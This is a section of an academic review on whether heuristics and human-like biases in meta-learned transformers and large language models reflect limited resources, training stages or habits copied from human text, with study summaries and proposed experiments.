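When a network serves as a model of people, nobody knows which tasks shaped the human strategy or which resource was scarce. When the network is itself the object of study, the researcher decides both. To call an artificial agent's heuristic resource-rational, a researcher needs:

1. a known task distribution, from which all of the agent's training came;
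2. a named resource, with a stated limit or price;
3. evidence that the strategy is close to the best one available under that limit;
4. a change in strategy when the limit or the tasks change.

The change in strategy matters because an agent might use a good strategy for reasons unrelated to the limit. The hardest requirement to meet is usually showing that a strategy is close to the best. BMI meets the other three requirements, but nobody has shown that its heuristics are the best possible at a given β.

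### Exploration with a short memory

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, limited an agent's memory to the most recent tokens, the units of input that encode its actions, observations and rewards. In one task, the agent repeatedly chose among three slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. In a second task, it crossed a small grid to reach a goal while avoiding holes. Each set of machines and each grid lasted 30 rounds on average. Training rewarded only earnings, with no bonus for exploring. In the table, 0 is the score of random choice and 1 is the score of an agent that knows the best option from the start.

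| Memory in tokens | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 | −0.05 | – |

Performance on the slot machines collapsed when memory dropped from 64 to 32 tokens. The grid required more memory because each round takes more steps. Scores also fell, to 0.04 on the slot machines and −0.05 on the grid, when a set of machines or a grid lasted only one round on average, presumably because information from one round was then rarely useful in the next.

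The study specifies which resource is limited, and behaviour changes with both that limit and the tasks. However, Rentschler and Roberts inferred the loss of exploration from lower earnings, and an agent that forgets what it has found earns less even if it explores just as much. The agent also may not have used the best strategy for a short memory. A player who remembers only the last round can stay with a machine after a win and switch at random after a loss. If the three machines pay out with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, this rule scores about 0.45 in the long run, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and always choosing the best machine scores 1. So either 32 tokens cannot hold one complete round, or the agent failed to learn a much better strategy.

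Rentschler and Roberts fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model with about three billion weights, rather than training an agent from scratch. The model had already learned from large amounts of text, so the task distribution was only partly known.

The agent explored the slot machines about as well even when training counted only the reward from the current round. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the network's estimates vary seemingly at random with the details of the context, which would produce something like Thompson sampling. If so, some of the exploration is a by-product of the architecture rather than a strategy that training selected for its later benefits.

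### Learning more from good news

People who play slot machines often learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Psychologists describe this kind of learning with the rule

new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value),

where α is the learning rate. Suppose a machine has a value of 0.5, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. With a learning rate of 0.4 for good news, a win raises the value to 0.7. With a rate of 0.1 for bad news, a loss lowers it only to 0.45.

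Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, asked whether this asymmetry is an error. They trained small transformers from scratch to earn rewards by choosing between pairs of machines, drawing each machine's chance of winning from a uniform distribution. They then fitted the learning rule to the trained agents' choices. The agents learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones for the machine they chose. When they could also see what the other machine would have paid, they showed the opposite pattern for that machine. When the task dictated the choice, they learned equally from both kinds of outcome.

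Earlier experiments had found the same three patterns in people. Because the agents also earned more than people did, Schubert and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may be a rational response to the task rather than a bias. In their reply to commentators, Binz and colleagues cite the result as a sign that some emotional aspects of learning emerge in meta-learned models without anyone building them in.

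The task distribution is known in this study, and the asymmetry changes with the type of feedback. But Schubert and colleagues did not vary any resource, so the results are not evidence about limited capacity.

The evidence that the strategy is close to the best possible is also indirect. The researchers trained the agents until their performance stopped improving but did not compare them with an exact solution. They also discounted future rewards by 20 per cent per choice, so a reward ten choices ahead counted for 11 per cent of its value. The best strategy under this discounting may differ from the one that earns the most total reward.

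The asymmetry might even come from the fitted rule. A Bayesian learner can start by treating every possible chance of winning as equally likely. After n outcomes from a machine, it then moves its estimate 1/(n + 3) of the way towards the next outcome. Its learning rate is 1/3 for the first outcome and 1/12 for the tenth, and is the same for wins and losses. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) fitted a rule with constant but separate learning rates to the choices of a Bayesian learner. The fit wrongly indicated that the learner favoured good news and news that confirmed its choices. Falling learning rates and a preference for confirming news both make a learner switch machines less often, so fitting a rule with constant rates makes the first look like the second.

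This warning applies to the agents that Schubert and colleagues trained, because such training should bring them close to a Bayesian learner. But it does not obviously explain why the asymmetry vanished when the task dictated the choice. Simulations of slot-machine tasks in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (2024) agree with the result, which gives some independent support to the idea that the asymmetry is useful. Researchers could settle the matter by refitting the agents' choices with a rule whose learning rates fall over time.

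### Memorising tasks or learning a general rule

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared two strategies that transformers develop when trained on a fixed set of tasks. In the simplest setting, each task is an urn containing balls of several colours. The researchers create the urns at random before training, and each training sequence consists of draws from one urn. The network has to predict the colour of the next ball.

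A network that memorises works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from, while one that generalises ignores those urns and relies on the draws alone, treating every possible share of red balls as equally likely beforehand. Suppose the two training urns hold 20 and 60 per cent red balls, and the first four draws are all red. The memorising strategy gives the next ball a 60 per cent chance of being red, and the generalising strategy gives it an 83 per cent chance. Memorising predicts better if the urn is one of the two from training, but generalising predicts better if it is a new urn with 90 per cent red balls.

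Memorising is the ideal observer's strategy for the training tasks. Generalising is better suited to new tasks, but it ignores part of the available information, so it is a heuristic in the sense used here. Why would a network trained only on the listed urns learn to generalise?

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The network favours memorising when the following quantity is positive and generalising when it is negative:

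γ N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much memorising lowers the average prediction loss. ΔC is the penalty for the extra complexity of memorising, which rises with the number of urns on the list. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data for each strategy with standard software and raised the compressed size to a fitted power. The constants γ and α are also fitted and describe how quickly the network learns from training (this α is not a learning rate for good or bad news).

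Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 1, α is 0.5, ΔL is 0.1 nats and ΔC is 100 nats. The network switches to memorising when 0.1 × √N reaches 100, which happens after a million steps. If a longer list of urns doubles ΔC, the switch takes four million steps. The formula predicts that the time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments largely confirmed this.

The same pattern appeared in urn, linear regression and classification tasks. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them, while those trained on many generalised. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalised at first, then memorised after longer training. The researchers fitted the formula's three constants across 11 training runs at a time, for each of 72 combinations of task and network settings. For regression, the formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variation in the networks'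 predictions. For classification, it agreed with 92 per cent of their answers, and for urns the rank correlation was 0.97.

The tasks are known, and the strategy changes with the number of tasks, the length of training and the width of the network. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell as width increased. But Wurgaft and colleagues assumed that networks prefer simple solutions and estimated this penalty from behaviour, whereas Binz and colleagues set β in advance. The formula compares only two strategies, so it cannot show that either is the best at its level of complexity. A network might do better by memorising half of the urns and using the general rule for the rest.

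### Heuristics as a stage of training

The main rival explanation is that training tends to produce simple solutions first, so an agent may use a heuristic only because its training is incomplete. In that case, training has not met the earlier condition that it must find the best solution.

The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues shows how closely the two explanations resemble each other. Dividing it by γN^(1−α) gives the condition for memorising as

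ΔL > ΔC / (γN^(1−α)).

The factor 1/(γN^(1−α)) acts as a penalty weight on complexity, as β does in BMI, but it falls during training. With the numbers above, it is 0.01 after 10,000 steps and 0.001 after a million. Early in training, a network with plenty of unused capacity can therefore behave as though using that capacity were heavily penalized.

A researcher could still call such a heuristic resource-rational if experience is the scarce resource, because the simple strategy may well be the best choice for a learner that has seen few examples. But this would not support a claim about limited storage, and the heuristic should then disappear with more training.

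Some heuristics are stages in training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on Markov chains, which are sequences in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. The networks first predicted the next state from how often each state had occurred, ignoring the current one. With enough different chains in training, they later switched abruptly to counting which states follow which. Their capacity stayed the same, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the earlier heuristic.

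*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) argues that the generalising strategy is an unfinished version of memorising. Turnbull and Simon studied kernel regression, a method that fits a combination of fixed mathematical functions to data, on the same kind of regression task. With little data, it learned the average of the training tasks. With more data, it came close to the general rule, and with more still it approached memorising, so the error on new tasks fell and then rose again. Turnbull and Simon did not penalise complexity, but the method learns smoother functions before more intricate ones. The evidence for the last stage is theoretical, because the experiments stop at 50,000 examples while the calculations extend to a trillion.

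Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers on task sets of the same size but removed the finer statistical details that distinguish one set from another. This substantially delayed memorisation, so the number of tasks alone does not determine which strategy a transformer uses.

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) reports that whether a network memorizes or generalizes depends on how fast its different parts learn. Each sequence contained 100 labeled items, followed by one of those items without its label. The network could remember the item's label from training or look it up in the sequence. It remembered labels when training included fewer than about 10,000 different items and looked them up when training included more.

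When Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorising part of the network separately, it learned sets of up to 50,000 items. The full network switched to looking up labels well before it ran out of room, so a shortage of capacity does not explain the switch. The time needed to memorise the set grew with the number of items, while the time needed to develop the lookup depended on the length of the sequence. Whichever finished first left little error for the other to correct. From these learning times, Nguyen and Reddy predicted that the switch point would rise with sequence length to the power 1.43, and they measured 1.41. A simple capacity limit gives no reason to expect that relationship.

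### How to tell a limit from a stage

Nguyen and Reddy propose that learning speed determines a network's strategy if the network would eventually finish memorising, and that capacity determines it otherwise. Gibson and colleagues found evidence of both cases in the same type of network. With fewer than about 94 chains, their transformers memorised the training set without first learning the general rule. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, they learned the general rule first and memorised the chains later. Above 7,000, they should keep using the general rule however long training continues.

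To test whether learning speed sets the lower threshold, the researchers slowed the part of training that produces the general rule, without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. The best strategy for a given capacity should not depend on how fast its parts develop, so the strategy the network learns near this threshold is not evidence that the strategy is optimal.

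The upper threshold looks more like a true capacity limit. Gibson and colleagues estimated it from the delay between the network learning the general rule and starting to beat it by memorising. For K chains, this delay grew in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², which makes it 25 times as long with 6,300 chains as with 3,500. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network had memorised, gave a similar threshold. Above it, the network apparently cannot store any of the chains reliably, so the general rule is plausibly the best strategy available. This study comes closer than the others to meeting all four requirements, but the claim that the rule lasts forever is an extrapolation.

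Four experiments would help to separate the explanations:

| Experiment | If the heuristic is a stage | If capacity is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train much longer under the same limit | The heuristic disappears | The heuristic stays |
| Change how fast parts of the network learn | The heuristic lasts for a longer or shorter time | The final strategy stays the same |
| Add capacity and train until behaviour settles | The final strategy stays the same | A more complex strategy replaces the heuristic |
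| Start with the complex strategy, then impose the limit | The complex strategy remains | The heuristic replaces it |

Tests of capacity need to train networks to the end, because a larger network may also learn faster. The effect of width in the study by Wurgaft and colleagues has this problem. Researchers also have to control the amount of data for each task. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment in which a group of rare tasks shared a tenth of the training data, so adding tasks left less data for each. The smallest networks stopped retrieving known tasks at about 32 rare tasks, and networks 16 times as wide stopped at about 390. But when the data per task was held constant, the network kept retrieving at every number of rare tasks tested, up to 256. Scarce data therefore caused the change of strategy, and capacity affected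 only the number of rare tasks at which it happened.

A strategy that persists may still not be the best one, because the network might switch to a better one with more training. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the time to switch can approach infinity when memorising and generalising make almost the same predictions. Chance can also determine which strategy a network learns. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on 94 chains from different random starting points, and some soon learned the general rule while others had not learned it after 50,000 steps. The networks had the same tasks and capacity, so unless the two strategies are equally good, some had not found the best one.

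BMI does well on the last experiment in the table. Its limited networks started as trained unrestricted networks, which often combined several cues when the ranking was known, so the single-cue rule was not just an early stage in learning that more complex strategy. Researchers could run the same test by taking a transformer that has memorised its tasks and training it further with a penalty on its description length. If it returned to the general rule and stayed there, the penalty would be responsible.

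Heuristics can also appear late in training. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes small transformers that first solved problems step by step and eventually learned to skip the intermediate step. Longer training would not remove this shortcut, because training leads to it. But a five-layer network ended up skipping the step just as a three-layer one did, so there is no sign that limited capacity caused the shortcut.

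## Biases of large language models: limited resources or habits copied from people

Large language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, whereas the small networks in the previous section learned mostly from tasks that researchers had designed. A language model's human-like errors may come from limited resources, as in BMI, but the model may also have learned them from people.

### Language models as meta-learned models

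In their reply to commentators, Binz and colleagues describe language models as a special case of meta-learned models. A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word, with the same training objective as in the insect example. They consider it special only because its training data amount to the whole internet. Once trained, it also learns in context, as the smaller meta-learned networks do.

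If they are right, the theorem about the best forecast applies to language models too. But a language model forecasts what somebody will write, and the best forecast of that can be wrong about the world. In the earlier factory example, a machine with its warning light on has a 30 per cent chance of being faulty, but someone who ignores the base rate would say 89 per cent. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who discuss this problem online write 89 and the rest write 30. A model that matches these proportions has an average loss of 0.67 nats per answer, compared with 1.42 for a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the popular one 0.1. Training would therefore favour the popular wrong answer even in a network with unlimited capacity.

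BMI could not have learned its heuristics this way, because no human judgement entered its training.

The comparison also fails after the first stage of training. To turn a text predictor into an assistant, companies train it further on example dialogues, on human ratings of its answers and on rewards for solving problems correctly. The theorem does not describe the result, because this later training scores the model on more than predicting text. A reward for correct answers would favour 30 in the factory problem, whatever people write online, and human ratings would favour whichever answer the raters liked.

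### Four explanations for base-rate neglect

If a language model answers 89 per cent in the factory problem, the simplest explanation is that it copied a mistake that many people made in its training text.

The model could also have adapted to the statistics of text that contains no reasoning errors. People tend to write about a warning light when something turns out to be wrong. Among 1,000 machines, 40 faulty ones and 95 sound ones have their lights on. If writers report all 40 faults but only five of the false alarms, 89 per cent of the written cases involve a fault. A model that had learned this frequency from the text would answer 89 per cent.

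The third possibility is limited capacity or computation. The correct answer takes several multiplications and a division. A network that is too small for this, or that has to answer immediately, may do best in training by relying on the warning light and ignoring the base rate. Finally, later training may have produced the error, for instance because raters preferred confident answers that fit the story.

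Each explanation implies a different remedy:

| Cause | Change that should remove the error |
|---|---|
| Copying | Correct people's answers to such problems in the training text, but leave the stories alone |
| Text statistics | Add the missing false alarms to the stories, but leave people's answers alone |
| Limited capacity or computation | Train a larger network on the same text, or allow more steps before the answer |
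| Later training | Return to the model as it was before later training, or use different ratings |

If language models copy their mistakes from people, larger models should reproduce those mistakes more faithfully, whereas if the mistakes come from limited capacity, larger models should make fewer of them. Adding reasoning steps is a less clear test, because people who write out their working probably make fewer mistakes, so a model that copies people might improve with more steps too.

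Rewording the problem is also a poor way to tell limited computation from copying. People neglect base rates less when they read natural frequencies, such as "of 10,000 machines, 400 faulty ones and 950 sound ones have their lights on". *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that the same wording helps language models. Limited computation predicts this because the wording leaves less to calculate, but copying also predicts it because a model that copies people should improve where they do.

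### How recent models do on tests of bias

Early language models often made classic human reasoning errors. GPT-3 rated a woman as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and *CogBias* cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

Recent models do much better when the numbers are set out plainly. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models on 20 newly written scenarios, each with base rates of 1, 10 and 30 per cent. For a test that detects 90 per cent of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others, the correct answers are 8, 50 and 79 per cent. Someone who ignored the base rate would answer 90 per cent every time. Jhang scored how strongly the answers followed the base rate, with 1 being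 correct and 0 complete neglect. All the models scored close to 1, even Qwen3-8B, which has only about 8 billion weights.

Small models did worse when the numbers appeared in a story. In a pilot test without hidden reasoning, GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30. Jhang then asked GPT-4o mini to work out the updated probability explicitly, which cut its error to 6 points. Asking instead for five weighted guesses raised the error to 19 points, although this also made the answer longer.

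These results favour limited computation as the explanation, because the same model improved when it wrote out the relevant steps. But each average comes from only four problems, and Jhang reports the size of the errors but not their direction, so some of them may not come from neglecting base rates.

Language models can match human scores on a task without reasoning as people do. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) reports more than 5,000 trials with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models did about as well as people on a base-rate task, but their reasoning was more rigid and rule-based. Like people, they also condemned a hypothetical person for making the same kind of judgement they had made. Limited capacity does not readily explain this inconsistency, because the models could make the judgement. Attitudes copied from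 people or later training on human ratings are more likely causes.

Some failures have no obvious human counterpart. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports two tests of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. In 0 to 10 per cent of cases, the models gave two events together a higher probability than one of them alone, the bank-teller error. In 27 to 47 per cent, their estimates moved the wrong way as the evidence grew stronger. The bank-teller error is famous, so both textbooks and later training may have taught models to avoid it. Random variation between separate answers could explain some of the estimates that moved the wrong way.

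Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that a model's size and age had opposite effects on its answers about beliefs and about preferences. They asked 12 models, all from the GPT-4 period or earlier, 16 classic questions 100 times each. Ten of the questions were about beliefs, including base rates. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two of these, the small but newer Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

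The six questions about preferences included a pair of gambles. Most people who have just received $1,000 prefer a sure extra $500 to a 50 per cent chance of $1,000. Most people who have just received $2,000 prefer a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500, although the possible final amounts are the same in both problems. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six questions, the newer Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

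The results on beliefs fit the limited-capacity explanation, but the results on preferences count against it. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings made the newer models' preferences more human. They could not test this because the models differed in size, training text and later training all at once. They also found that telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers modestly more rational, so at least some of the errors were not forced by the size of the network.

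### Whether longer reasoning removes biases

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If their biases come from too little computation, more reasoning should reduce them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models from four companies, all released in 2025 or earlier. The test covered six biases, with five short scenarios about management decisions for each. Every scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to provoke the bias. Kraishan limited the reasoning models to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens of reasoning, and collected 12,350 answers in all.

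The bias score is the difference between the answers to the two versions, as a share of the answer scale. It is positive if the answers move in the direction typical of people. The average size of the score across all biases, ignoring direction, was 0.031 higher for reasoning models than for comparable models without reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No model's biases reliably shrank as it used more tokens.

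The length of the models' reasoning varied less than the token limits suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than about 800 tokens on any scenario, GPT-5.1 used about 117 regardless of the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The results therefore provide little evidence about much longer reasoning. Base-rate neglect was not among the six biases tested.

Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, was the only bias that went in the same direction as in people. It moved answers by 16 per cent of the scale. Asking the model to repeat the numbers in the question before answering reduced this by 1.5 points, though that could be chance. Within the range tested, anchoring does not seem to result from too little reasoning.

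Jhang's results on anchoring are more mixed. Jhang had models estimate factual quantities and told them in the prompt that the anchor came from an unrelated random-number generator. On an index where 1 means that estimates moved as far as the anchors did, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95 and gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion weights, scored 0.04. The difference is consistent with limited capacity as the cause, but the two models also had different training, and only the larger one reasoned before answering.

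In several tests, language models showed the opposite bias from people. In Kraishan's study, framing a choice as a gain or a loss moved the models' answers by 34 per cent of the scale, in the opposite direction from people's. Jhang found a reversal of hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave known outcomes slightly lower probabilities when asked to judge them as if they did not know the outcome.

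We would not expect a model that copies people to show the opposite of a human bias, and limited capacity gives no particular reason to expect this either. Kraishan suggests that later training overcorrected human biases, but did not compare the models before and after that training.

### Models before and after later training

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models, which have only been trained to predict text, with versions that have had further training. They used Psych-201, their collection of transcripts from psychology experiments, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured the probability that each model gave to the participants' responses.

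In almost every comparison, base models predicted people's behavior better than versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The average disadvantage was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the gap for instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language.

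Finished models did not predict people better than base models, as they should have if later training were the main source of human-like behaviour. The researchers suggest that base models capture human heuristics, which training for correct answers then overwrites. This favours the view that models copy their biases from people, although a model adapted to the statistics of text might show the same pattern. A model can also predict a biased person without being biased itself, because the transcripts include each participant's earlier responses, from which it can learn that person's habits.

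Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested the source of biases more directly by swapping training data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on its own set of instructions and on the other's, repeated each combination with three random seeds, and measured 32 biases.

The base model affected the biases more than the instructions did. One test measured belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects whether people accept a valid argument. On a scale from −1 to 1, the original instruction training had moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most versions of each model were still biased in the same direction as the original. Across all 32 biases, grouping the models by base model gave a clustering score of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for grouping by instructions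 and 0.01 for random groups. The best possible score is 1, so even the models that shared a base model were only loosely clustered.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly come from the first stage of training. But both base models scored near zero on belief bias, so later training was needed for it to appear. The swap also cannot separate copying from people from the effects of text statistics or capacity, because the two base models differ in architecture and size as well as in text.

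Comparing a base model with its finished version also does not show which part of later training matters. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out that the two versions differ in several ways at once, because later training combines human ratings with instruction training, safety filtering and changes of format. Testing the conjecture of Bini and colleagues about ratings would require a company to release models from between these steps.

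### Learning from wins and losses

Besides training agents from scratch, Schubert and colleagues studied Claude 1.3, an early language model from Anthropic. They described slot machines to it in words, and each prompt listed the results of its previous choices. In the first experiment, the model visited four casinos 24 times each, and every machine paid either 50 cents or nothing.

Claude's learning rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse ones. If Claude values a machine at 25 cents, a win raises that estimate to about 47 cents, while a loss lowers it only to 22.5. People show the same asymmetry, but less strongly. As with people, the asymmetry reversed for machines that Claude had not chosen, and it disappeared when Claude was told in the prompt that someone else had played.

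The agents trained from scratch showed all three patterns without any human text, so the patterns can arise without copying. This makes adaptation to the task a plausible explanation for Claude as well, but Claude may still have learned the patterns from people. Its stronger asymmetry doesn't rule out copying, because the researchers set it to always give its most probable answer, which can exaggerate a mild tendency. The earlier warning about falling learning rates also applies, since the researchers fitted the same kind of rule to Claude's choices.

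Schubert and colleagues suggest a test that could separate the two explanations. People learn asymmetrically even in some situations where it is a disadvantage. Claude should do the same there if it copied people, but the asymmetry should weaken or disappear if it adapted to earning rewards.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Researchers can also look inside a network to see how it reaches an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models solve problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out steps. They replaced a single unit's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

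Most of these units follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a more likely answer. If a second unit does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, then the first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also fits the third. The rules together give the right answer, though none of them could do so alone.

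Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important units to such rules and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the relevant problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Each rule is a heuristic, but together they are closer to a weighted sum of many cues.

Copying is an unlikely explanation for these rules. People usually learn to subtract digit by digit, and they do not write about checking whether an answer lies between 150 and 180. The rules seem instead to have developed during training as a way to produce a number in one pass. They were not just an early stage, at least in the model whose training the researchers could follow. They built up gradually and already explained most of that model's accuracy when it first performed well.

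The models may use rules because they can do only limited computation in a single pass, but a shortage of storage does not explain their mistakes well. Llama3-70B has almost nine times as many weights as Llama3-8B and uses a similar mechanism. On average, more rules applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the correct answer less total support.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models use many of the same units for equations, word problems and computer code. Sometimes a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another. Copying the activity of the shared units from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of these failures in addition and subtraction. The model already had the rules it needed, but the other format had not activated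 them properly. Small models that handle base rates in a table but not in a story might fail for a similar reason, though nobody has checked.

### Whether any bias is the best use of a resource

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, make the most direct claim that language models are resource-rational. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models puzzles with up to 16 on-off variables, two of which determined an outcome by a logical rule the model knew. A model could test one pair at a time, or use each observation to eliminate pairs. Hu and colleagues argue that elimination takes more working memory because the model has to keep track of all the remaining pairs.

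The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and increasingly switched to elimination when there were more, but less so when each observation ruled out fewer pairs. For example, 16 variables form 120 pairs. If eight variables are on and the outcome is positive, 28 pairs remain when the rule requires both variables in the pair to be on, and 64 remain when it requires exactly one to be on.

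The switch looks sensible, and no reward in training had explicitly penalised the models for using more computation. But Hu and colleagues did not measure how much computation each strategy used or calculate which was best for a given puzzle. A second language model classified the strategies from the written reasoning, and its labels matched human labels in 86 per cent of test cases. The tested models could also have learned from text when people use each strategy.

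When computation is scarce, models often use it poorly. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave each of six leading models several problems to solve within a single budget. It measured how often a model changed its strategy in response to new evidence and the remaining budget. Only one model exceeded 50 per cent on this measure, although five of the six did substantive work on more than half of the problems. The 50 per cent mark is only a reference point, so the benchmark does not show how far the models were from the best possible use of the budget.

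None of these studies shows that a heuristic in a deployed language model is the best use of an identified resource, because none meets the four requirements set out in the previous section. Companies rarely publish all the text and ratings they train on, so outsiders do not know the task distribution. A limit on reasoning tokens identifies a resource, but Kraishan's results show that a model may ignore the limit or use far less than it allows. No study has compared a model's heuristic with the best strategy available under the same limit.

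Researchers could come closer with an open model such as OLMo, whose training text is public. They could train several sizes on the original text, on a version with people's mistakes about base rates corrected, and on a version with the missing false alarms added. Testing each model before and after the same later training would cover all four explanations. If only the small models neglected base rates, even on the corrected texts and after long training, limited capacity would be the likely cause. The researchers would still have to search for a better strategy that fits in a network of the same size.
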